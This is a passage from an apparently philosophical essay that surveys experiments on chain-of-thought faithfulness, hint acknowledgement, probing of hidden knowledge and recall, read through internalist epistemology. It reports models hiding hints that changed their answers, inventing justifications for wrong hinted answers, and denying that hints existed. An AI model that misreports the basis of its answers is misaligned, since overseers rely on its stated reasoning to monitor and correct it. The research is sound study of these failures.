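Researchers had to trace features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to show that it had worked backwards from a user's figure to a cosine. A simpler experiment can test for the same kind of influence without examining the model's internals. Experimenters give a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, and then ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches from B to D, the hint probably caused the change, since nothing else in the prompt is different. The experimenters collect these cases and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the professor.

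Write a₀ for the answer without the hint, a₁ for the answer with it, and h for the option it favours. The hint counts as having influenced the model when a₀ ≠ h and a₁ = h. The score is then

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Researchers usually call this score "faithfulness", but it covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, omitting the hint. A model that always mentions the hint could still misdescribe everything else about how it reached its answer.

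Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The models moved towards the favoured option and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the influence. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the logic of the test as roughly holding the written reasoning constant while the answer changes. If the answer can change while the reasoning stays the same, it doesn't depend on the written reasoning alone.

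### How often models acknowledge the hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering. Averaged over six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it in 39%. Claude acknowledged hints more often than R1, 41% of the time against 19%, for a class that included a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

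The team at Anthropic expected that a model would mention hints more often if it relied more on its written reasoning, so they gave an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further training that rewarded correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints favoured. It learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, yet in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and it often made up a justification for the wrong answer. Both kinds of training rewarded only the answer, so an accurate explanation had no advantage over a false one.

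In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions with hints that always favoured a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation.

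R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests the difference could be because his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard and the version of R1 he used may have changed. James Chua and Owain Evans had obtained 59% for R1 in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* Because the results vary this much between studies, no single rate should be quoted as R1's degree of access to its reasons.

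The choice of judge matters as much as the wording of the hint. Young also scored the answers with a procedure that searched them for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint appealed to | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
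| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The relative rankings differ between the two procedures in Young's figures, although he considers them stable. Expert opinion moves from second lowest to highest, and the model Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first. The likely reason is that the word search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time but in many cases did not present the opinion as the reason for their answer.

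### Hints that agree with the right answer

A wrong hint gives a model something to explain, because it conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise have reached. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) compared wrong hints with right ones on 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as five birds on a branch. Without a hint, R1 solved all but one. Cornish and Rogers then added a "dev note" giving (A) as the correct answer. R1 mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where the note was wrong (94.6%), but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right (1.4%).

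These percentages cover all of R1's responses, including the large majority in which the note made no difference to the answer. The note changed R1's answer from the correct option to (A) in 31 cases, and R1 acknowledged it in 30 of them. In one of those 30, R1 worked out that the bird was the raven, option (B), pointed out that the developer's note conflicted with this, and answered (A) with a caveat. That response states the basis for its answer about as openly as an access internalist could ask.

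R1's omission of the correct notes is easy to defend. The clues were enough to solve each puzzle, and someone who has solved a puzzle doesn't normally add that she was also told the answer. Cornish and Rogers reply that R1 still had to choose to ignore the note, and that a faithful account would report that choice. But an account of why someone believes something need not list everything she set aside. Their stronger evidence is that R1 rechecked its work in about 62% of cases without a hint but in only 45% when the note was correct. So the note affected how R1 worked even when R1 didn't mention it. It may have been part of R1's basis for treating the matter as settled, even if the clues were its basis for the answer.

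### Hints that work through the reasoning

A chain of thought can also pass on a hint's influence without naming the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let Y be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, C₀ the reasoning it writes without the hint, and C₁ the reasoning it writes with it. On the usual definitions,

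direct effect = Y(hint, C₀) − Y(no hint, C₀)

indirect effect = Y(no hint, C₁) − Y(no hint, C₀).

A hint can affect the answer directly, or indirectly by changing the written reasoning. When metadata in the prompt gave the answer outright, the direct effect generally dominated, which suggests that the models mostly wrote their reasoning to fit an answer they already had. When black squares hinted at the answer more subtly, the indirect effect dominated, so the reasoning did influence the answer, although the hint had influenced the reasoning.

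*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that this is common. A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to bring up next, and a hint can bias them one after another. Similarly, a juror who dislikes the defendant might dwell on the fingerprints and hurry past the alibi. If the fingerprints then convince her, they are part of the basis for her verdict. Her explanation is incomplete because it omits her dislike, but it isn't fabricated.

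The most encouraging result for chain of thought comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to detect that it was using one. Anthropic had allowed for this possibility, since its own questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

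METR's monitor only had to detect that the model was using the clue, whether or not the model named it as its reason. But if the steps that apply the clue are in the text and the answer depends on them, the model can read its grounds for the answer there, much as it can in a long multiplication. The low acknowledgement rates come mainly from questions on which a model can use the hint without writing anything about it.

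### Having the evidence and naming the basis

When a hint is stated in plain words, a model can have access to it even if its written reasoning leaves it out. The remark about the professor is a sentence in the model's context, and the model can quote it on request, so the hint clearly passes the test of reach.

Many hints are also good evidence. A professor's opinion is testimony from someone likely to know, and an answer key is stronger evidence, even if the model had no right to see it. If the professor is wrong, the evidence is misleading, but it can still justify a false belief. A model that switches to D after reading the professor's opinion may therefore have propositional justification for D, based on evidence available to it.

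The model fails to name the basis of its answer. Anthropic illustrates this with a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer. A hint favours "fish", which is wrong, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. Perhaps its answer rests on the hint rather than the argument, in which case the ground it omits may well be better than the one it offers. If the answer rests on the argument, the model is like Turri's Miss Not, who has respectable evidence but bases her belief on something worse. The model possesses the same evidence either way, and the question is whether its belief is doxastically justified.

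This difference matters for Alston's version of internalism, which requires that the ground of a belief be accessible. If the answer rests on the hint, its ground is accessible, so a misleading explanation is weaker evidence that the model fails his condition than it was for 36 + 59, where the model never reported the intermediate results it had used. The explanation does undercut his rationale for the condition, because if the model defends "fish" with an invented argument, its real ground is never exposed to criticism. The case that the model satisfies BonJour's version is weaker, since that version requires a justified belief about one's own justification, and the model's only statement on the subject is wrong.

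Smithies can accept all these results, because his conditions concern only propositional justification. An experimenter who inserts a hint is like Smithies's demon, who secretly changes the basis of a belief, but the hint also changes the evidence.

Some hints are harder to reach. When Cornish and Rogers rearranged eight worked examples so that the right answer was always (A), they searched R1's reasoning by hand and found no sign that it had detected the pattern, which also hardly affected its answers. R1 could have quoted any of the examples, but the evidence was a regularity across all eight, which it may not have been able to report. The older models that Turpin tested did respond to a pattern of this kind without mentioning it. In such cases, a missing acknowledgement may be a failure of reach as well as of basis.

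### Omission and ignorance

A model might leave out a hint because it has no information that the hint influenced its answer, or because it has that information but doesn't write it down. Only the first would be a failure of access, while the second would be a failure of candour or perhaps just a habit of style.

Models often mention a hint in their reasoning and then leave it out of their final answer. Young's keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. A model writes its answer with the reasoning still in its context, so it has access to the hint it leaves out. It may have learned that final answers should discuss the question and not the process. The reasoning could leave things out too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cautions that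 reasoning is a second stream of generated text and not a direct readout of the model's computation.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied three small models whose reasoning did not mention the hint. They trained probes, classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to identify the hinted option. In one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, a probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The activations evidently contained information about the hint again as the model approached its answer, although the text never mentioned it.

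Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to predict, before the model had written a word, whether the hint would change its answer. Given one random case in which the hint changed the answer and one in which it didn't, the probes scored the first higher between 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the idea that a model sometimes settles on the hinted option early and then writes reasoning to support it. But a probe could also succeed by detecting that the model is unsure of its answer, since a hint is more likely to change an unsure model's answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use play any causal role.

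A related study, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), tracked how activations change from layer to layer as a model writes. Its classifier distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning with a balanced accuracy of about 74%, where chance is 50%, and did better than a model that judged the text alone. Such results show that a researcher can detect something the model doesn't report, but not that the model could have reported it. Similarly, a brain scan that predicts a person's choice doesn't show that she could have predicted it by reflection.

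Some evidence suggests that what a model represents can differ from what it is about to write. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave models mathematics problems, many of them impossible to solve because of missing or contradictory information. They trained one probe to detect whether a problem was solvable and another to detect whether the model would describe it as solvable. Prompts suggesting that a problem might be impossible changed the second probe's output far more often than the first's. With Google's Gemma-4-31B, the strongest general cue changed only the second probe's output in 55% of cases and only the first's in 8%. It is generous to call what the first probe detects "knowledge", because that probe learned from the correct answers and not from anything the model could be shown to believe.

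Researchers can then ask the model whether the hint made a difference, but some models deny having seen one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using a hint. That denial misdescribes the prompt, which the model could have checked, so it is poor evidence that the model had no access to the hint.

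An admission would also be hard to interpret. Someone who reads a question, a professor's opinion and an answer that agrees with the professor can guess that the opinion mattered, and a model could make the same guess from the same text. A better test would include cases where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. If the model's replies to the follow-up question separated those cases from the ones where the hint changed its answer, and did so better than an outside reader of the same transcript could, that would be evidence that the model had access to what caused its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained their later probes to make this distinction, so researchers already have the cases they need.

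Even a model with excellent access to its states might struggle to tell whether a hint made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened without the hint. The experimenter knows because she ran the question both with and without it, but the model that sees the hint has no record of the other run. The model might still report that it gave the professor's opinion a lot of weight, which is closer to what Alston's condition requires.

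On present evidence, models often omit hints that they could have mentioned, but whether they know how much a hint influenced them remains open.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Models can also give misleading reasons for an answer when the prompt contains no planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they reversed the question, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one response printed in the paper, it argued that "south of"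 means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and its errors followed that lean. The rate of unfaithful pairs varied greatly between models.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
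| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length do well on this measure, but more reasoning doesn't always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed more thinking, its rate of unfaithful reasoning rose slightly, because it invented reasons for answering yes or no to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

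The researchers suspect that a model leans towards one answer because of how the question is phrased and then finds an argument for it. Their probes could partly predict this lean before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that different phrasings may instead lead the model to recall different facts. Models sometimes gave the same film two release dates, depending on the order of the question. If the phrasing affected only which date the model recalled, then the model did base its answer on that date, and its explanation would be accurate even though its recall was unreliable.

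If the lean does explain the answers, these cases differ from the hint experiments, because a tendency to say no is not evidence about rivers or films and appears nowhere in the context for the model to quote. It is a cause of the answer but not a reason for it, like the sight of Sylvia that made Plantinga's tea drinker scald his leg. Internalists who require access to grounds need not require access to causes of this kind. They can still object that the answer lacks a good ground, since the model would have abandoned its argument if the question had been reversed.

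Arcuschin and colleagues also found models taking illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics problems. The models jumped to a correct conclusion and presented it as proved. When the researchers showed a model the same step in a separate run, it classified the step as illogical. The model could therefore assess the step, but when it wrote the proof it either did not do so or did not report the result. In terms of the four questions, the model could tell that the support was missing but relied on the step anyway.

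### People who misreport the causes of their choices

People show a similar tendency to say no when asked whether a cue influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" as a pair were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent as people who had not. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

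Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain themselves with common-sense theories of why people do things. Observers who had only heard a description of the situation tended to give the same explanations as the participants. Many of the participants' explanations were therefore not introspective if we judge them by how they were produced, even when they happened to be right.

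Critics soon questioned how much this showed. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that the experimenters had found such effects by comparing many people, whereas each participant saw only her own case. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people report fairly accurately on what they are attending to at the moment and mostly go wrong when someone asks them later about causes they never attended to.

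The first criticism also applies to a model, which sees only one version of the question. The second applies less, because when a model leaves out the professor's opinion, the opinion is still in its context, and the model is writing its reasoning at the time rather than recalling it later. A better human comparison is Anthropic's example of a student who receives a note with an answer before an exam, gives that answer and explains it without mentioning the note. Most people would suspect her of hiding the note before they doubted that she knew about it.

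The shoppers' inability to say why they chose the stockings doesn't show that access internalism is too demanding, because the theory doesn't require people to identify every cause of their judgements. The position of the stockings was no reason to prefer them, so an internalist can say that the shoppers missed a cause of their choice but not a ground for it. The experiments are a problem for a version that requires a believer to be right about what her belief rests on. People who are wrong about the causes of such simple choices are probably wrong about the basis of many ordinary beliefs, including some that everybody would count as justified. Defenders of that version would have to deny that those beliefs are justified or relax the requirement, for people as much as for models.

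Human confabulation therefore excuses a model that can't detect its own tendency to say no. It also shows that an answer can be justified even when the explanation given for it is false. But it doesn't similarly excuse leaving out the professor's opinion, which was a reason for the answer and which the model could have quoted.

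## Asking a model for facts stored in its weights

A model can quote a professor's opinion from its prompt, but it can retrieve a fact stored in its weights only by self-querying, which means answering a question from a user or from itself. Self-querying is the model's counterpart to a person searching their memory, and human memory was a problem for internalists before anyone applied their theory to machines.

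### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

At any given moment, a person is thinking about almost none of what she knows. In "Internalism Exposed" (1999), Alvin Goldman used this fact to object to the view that only conscious states can justify beliefs. A woman who is busy cooking still knows her address and is presumably justified in believing it, but nothing in her current experience or conscious thought supports the belief. If the view were right, nearly all her beliefs would be unjustified.

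Feldman and Conee answer that a stored belief can have a stored justification, since memories can support a belief even when the person is thinking about neither. Goldman had objected to an earlier proposal of this sort with the example of a train passenger who has just woken from a nap and still has his eyes shut. Opening them would give him experiences that justify beliefs about the landscape, but he isn't justified in those beliefs yet. Feldman and Conee agree about the passenger, but reply that he only has the potential to acquire evidence, whereas a memory is evidence that a person already has.

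In later work they proposed that someone who has learned a proposition and not forgotten it is disposed to recall it as something she knows, and that this disposition gives her some justification for believing it (Frise 2016, *Internalism and the Problem of Stored Beliefs*). Frise would improve the proposal by including dispositions to recall other things that clearly point to the proposition. In his example, Gil believes that he once swam in the Gulf of Mexico. Gil wouldn't recall this directly, but he would recall that he swam at Pensacola and that Pensacola's beaches are on the Gulf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* notes that critics have asked why a disposition to recall should be evidence at all.

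A model that has to search the web for the capital of France is like the passenger with his eyes shut, while one that writes "Paris" whenever someone asks is more like a person with an ordinary memory. A model whose weights contain a fact that it seldom or never produces is harder to classify.

### Correct answers that never come out

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three modestly sized open-weight models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Another model marked the answers. If the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it by hand.

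They then checked how well the correct answers could be told from the incorrect ones with information from the model. Each correct answer forms a pair with each incorrect one, and the measure for a question is

K = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score / all pairs.

One kind of score uses only the model's output probabilities, either the probability that the model writes the answer or the probability that it writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The other kind comes from a probe trained on the model's activations for a separate set of questions. K was higher with the probe in every comparison, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

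One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. When the researchers had Gemma judge the candidates one at a time, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked the two correct answers above all four wrong ones.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

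### What a probe shows about knowledge

Because the probe was trained on different questions, its success is good evidence that the model contains information that doesn't appear in its answers. Some of the 9% may be luck. The Volvo question had six candidates, so a random ordering would put the two correct ones at the top one time in fifteen. But luck doesn't explain why the probe did better for all three models and all four kinds of question.

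As with the probes for hints, the probe could succeed partly by detecting the model's uncertainty. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by ranking all the candidate answers to the same question. It is also unknown whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

Xiros and colleagues tested this directly with their separate probes for whether a mathematics problem was solvable and whether the model would treat it as solvable. One problem asked how many licence plates have two different letters and then required the two letters to be the same. Llama answered 1,170, although the first probe classified the problem as unsolvable. To find out whether the model used what the probes detected, the researchers "steered" it by adding a probe's direction to the activations:

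h′ = h + m·α·w

where w is the direction, α is the average size of the activations at that layer and m sets the strength.

In two of Alibaba's Qwen models, steering made the models decline more impossible problems, but without a safeguard it also made them give up on many problems they could solve. In Gemma and Llama, steering had no measurable effect on how often the model declined. Gemma was also the model in which hints that a problem might be impossible most often changed the second probe's output but not the first's. So the clearest separation between what a model "knows" and what it writes came from a model whose writing neither direction seems to control.

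An access internalist can't count information as part of a model's evidence if only a probe can find it, and would also exclude a preference that the model follows but can't yet report.

### Fifty attempts at one fact

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 2% of its samples. The probability that the answer appears at least once in 50 independent samples is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With 149 samples the probability passes 95%, so someone who read through them would probably find the fact and might conclude that the model had access to it all along.

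But nearly all the other samples are wrong, and the model has to recognise the right one. If some wrong answer turns up in 10% of the samples, choosing the most frequent answer will usually give a wrong answer. A model that guessed at random among 50 possible answers would also be right 2% of the time, and would have the same 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once, so producing it isn't enough for access.

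Gekhman and colleagues compared ways of choosing from the 1,000 samples. These are the averages for their three models:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| No sampling: the likeliest token at each step | 21.2% |
| The most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| The sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The sample that the probe ranked highest | 23.7% |
| A correct sample whenever there was one | 44.3% |

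When sampled repeatedly, the models produced a correct answer at least once for more than twice as many questions as they got right without sampling. The realistic methods, including the probe, recovered at most a small part of the difference. Similarly, a woman might recite the names of fifty towns, hoping to name her grandfather's birthplace. Unless one of the names strikes her as right, she doesn't know where he was born, even if she has just said it.

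### Questions asked backwards

A model may also recognize a fact but fail to recall it when a question reverses the order in which the model learned it. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on "A is B" often fail when given B and asked for A, a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the famous band that played its first gig there. Such failures suggested that models had learned these facts in only one direction.

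Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point, and as known if the model could reliably answer four questions about it, two in each direction. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first. This standard for knowing is strict, since a model that answers only three of the four questions fails it. Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly as large a share of facts from the least-read pages as from the most-read ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

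GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. With multiple-choice questions, reversal did not clearly lower the accuracy of any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them. However, when "Oasis" is among the options, a model could also find the answer by recalling the Boardwalk from Oasis, which requires the association in only one direction. On either explanation, the list of options gave the model something it had failed to produce alone.

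### Reasoning as a search of memory

When a model reasons before answering, it can come up with the options itself. Reasoning cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. This suggests that on simple questions the models use reasoning mainly to find stored facts rather than work out new ones.

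In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models answer questions that don't require it. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The extra tokens evidently let the model do more computation, regardless of what they mean. When a model recovers an answer this way, its text contains no evidence for the answer.

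Reasoning with real content helped more than filler. Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but when allowed to reason, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had recalled, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It again answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

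The first nine kings helped the model recall the tenth, but they are not evidence that the tenth was Birendra. Someone who had never heard of him could memorise all nine names and still not know who came next. By contrast, Gil's swim at Pensacola does support his belief that he swam in the Gulf. A related fact in a chain of thought may therefore help a model recall an answer without being a reason to believe it, so it would be a mistake for the model to cite the first nine kings as evidence.

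A model can also prompt itself with facts it has made up. On one set of questions, Gemini's answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained in comparisons between different attempts at the same question.

Models don't always reason in the way that best retrieves the knowledge stored in their weights. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved its recall by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of questions, even though it already reasons by default. Further training could also teach models to retrieve this knowledge better.

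### How much prompting is too much

Philosophers have asked how much help a person can need to recall something before we should say she no longer has access to it. Matthew McGrath describes a man, whom Frise calls Fargo, who has forgotten his childhood phone number but would recall it if someone suggested the right digits. McGrath thinks Fargo isn't justified in believing anything about the number until someone does. Defenders of dispositions can reply that Fargo has no disposition to recall the number because he has forgotten it. Frise therefore invents Margo, whose number is still in her long-term memory but who can't recall it when simply asked, only when someone suggests the right digits. Frise argues that she should suspend judgement, even if a trustworthy psychologist assures her that she still has the number in memory.

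Frise doubts that a requirement for the item to be easy to recall can be made precise. Margo recalls her number quickly once she has the right cue, though few cues work. That doesn't make her disposition weak, just as bubble wrap doesn't make a vase less fragile. Psychologists have also found that cues help to shape what people recall. So what someone is disposed to recall depends on more than what she has learned and not forgotten. This applies at least as much to a model, which computes its answer afresh from the weights and the prompt.

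A better measure for models is how much of the answer the prompt supplies. There are ten million seven-digit phone numbers, so picking one out takes about 23 bits. A question with four options leaves the model only 2 bits to supply, and a yes-or-no question leaves 1. Rewording a question usually doesn't supply any more of the answer, so a model that needs a different wording still retrieves the fact itself. The same is true of a model that has to write a page of reasoning first. Repeated sampling doesn't supply any of the answer either, though the model then has to pick the right answer from its samples. In the 9% of cases in the *Inside-Out* experiment, the researchers supplied the whole answer, and the probe, rather than the model, recognised it.

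The encoding test of Calderon and colleagues needs a further condition. It gives the model about a hundred words of the original article. The passage doesn't contain the answer, but a model given only the question probably couldn't reproduce the passage. If a model can recall a fact only with that passage in front of it, the fact is hard to count as available on reflection. A reasonable standard is that the model must be able to get from the question to the fact using cues it can find for itself, and then distinguish the fact from the alternatives. By this standard, a fact that takes a minute of reasoning to recall is accessible, but Margo's number is not.

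By this standard, Margo becomes justified in believing her number once someone suggests the right digits and she recalls it. This is odd, because a bare question isn't testimony and told her nothing new about the world. A model could likewise be justified in an answer under one prompt and not under another, even with the same weights. If accessibility affects which action is right, the prompt's wording could affect that too. A mentalist who counts the stored information as a mental state can say that the justification was there all along.

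### Forgotten evidence

Even when a model recalls a fact easily, it has usually lost whatever evidence it had for that fact. Goldman's other problem for internalists concerns people in this position. In his example, Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. She still believes this but has forgotten where she learned it. Her belief seems justified, and an externalist can explain this by the reliability of her source and her memory.

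Feldman and Conee offer two internalist explanations. The vividness of Sally's recollection and her feeling of confidence may justify the belief. Or she may have other support, such as what she has heard about vegetables in general and her knowledge that she is usually right about this sort of thing. Goldman then changes the story so that Sally's source was a disreputable tabloid, and concludes that her belief is unjustified. Feldman and Conee disagree, arguing that if she had also learned from the *Times* that peas are healthy and had forgotten both sources, it would be unreasonable to give up one belief and keep the other. They say that both beliefs are justified, but that the one about broccoli isn't knowledge because she is right by luck.

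A model is in Sally's position for nearly everything it learned in training, from good sources and bad. Barnett's *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence* describes a "diachronic" form of internalism that also counts past mental states, which would let Sally rely on having once read the article. A model probably could not do the same, since training adjusted its weights to predict the article and nothing suggests that it ever considered the article as evidence. Feldman and Conee's explanations are more promising for models, but they require either something like a feeling of confidence or information about the model's own reliability.

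### Whether a model knows what it knows

A model may have an easy way of finding out what it believes. On the transparency view, which the philosopher Alex Byrne defends, a person answers the question "do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true. Someone who wonders whether she believes that Paris is the capital of France thinks about France rather than examining her mind. If she concludes that Paris is its capital, she can say that she believes it.

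A model could answer whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France by answering whether Paris is the capital. It wouldn't need to represent its own weights or activations, because the same computation answers both questions. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguish procedures of this kind from a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own hidden states, which they think current evidence doesn't establish. Access internalism may not require that capacity. Although the method involves thinking about the world, each thinker can use it only to learn her own beliefs. A user who considers whether Paris is the capital learns what he believes, not what the model believes.

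However, the question already contains p, so the model has to recognize p rather than recall it. The method could also lead Gemma to conclude that it believes both that Volvo Buses makes the B58 and that BMW Group does. Even when the method reveals what the model believes, it doesn't reveal what the belief is based on.

Confidence might fill part of this gap if it tracks accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

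P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

When a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration isn't enough for the model to know which facts it has. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence for remembered facts and guesses.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) tested this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The models' numerical statements of confidence predicted correctness poorly. The probability they assigned to "True" predicted it much better and beat the probability of writing the answer in every comparison, though the probe did better still. The models therefore had information about which answers were right that their stated confidence didn't convey.

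Work from 2026 on unanswerable questions supports the same conclusion. According to Xiros and colleagues, Polina Kirichenko and her co-authors found that models often make up answers to such questions, and that training models to reason makes them worse at declining. In experiments by Xiros and colleagues, models declined more of the impossible mathematics problems when the prompt warned that a problem might be unsolvable, and they rarely declined solvable ones under any prompt. The models could apparently tell the two kinds of problem apart better than their default behaviour suggested.

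Confidence can track accuracy even if nothing in the model monitors its memory. When several answers compete, for instance, each gets a lower probability, which lowers the model's confidence. Singh and colleagues point out that people's apparent insight into their own memories can likewise come from shallow cues such as familiarity. Confidence of this kind may be enough for Feldman and Conee's first explanation, since Sally's feeling of confidence can support her belief even if she hasn't studied how her memory works.

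Their second explanation requires more, because Sally has to know that she is usually right about such things. A model's confidence about capital cities could be perfectly calibrated even if the model had no information about how often it gets them right, since it may have no record of its past answers. A statement from the model that it rarely makes mistakes about capitals may only repeat what people have written about language models.

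## Trained preferences that a model follows before it can report them

Researchers can rule out this kind of repetition by giving a model traits that nobody has written about. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious decisions. The examples never described the tendency they displayed, but the trained models could still report with significant accuracy whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, without any clue in the prompt.

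"Risk-seeking" is such a broad description that a model could get it right with little information about how it makes any particular decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore tested whether models can report their preferences numerically.

### Random preferences for a hundred characters

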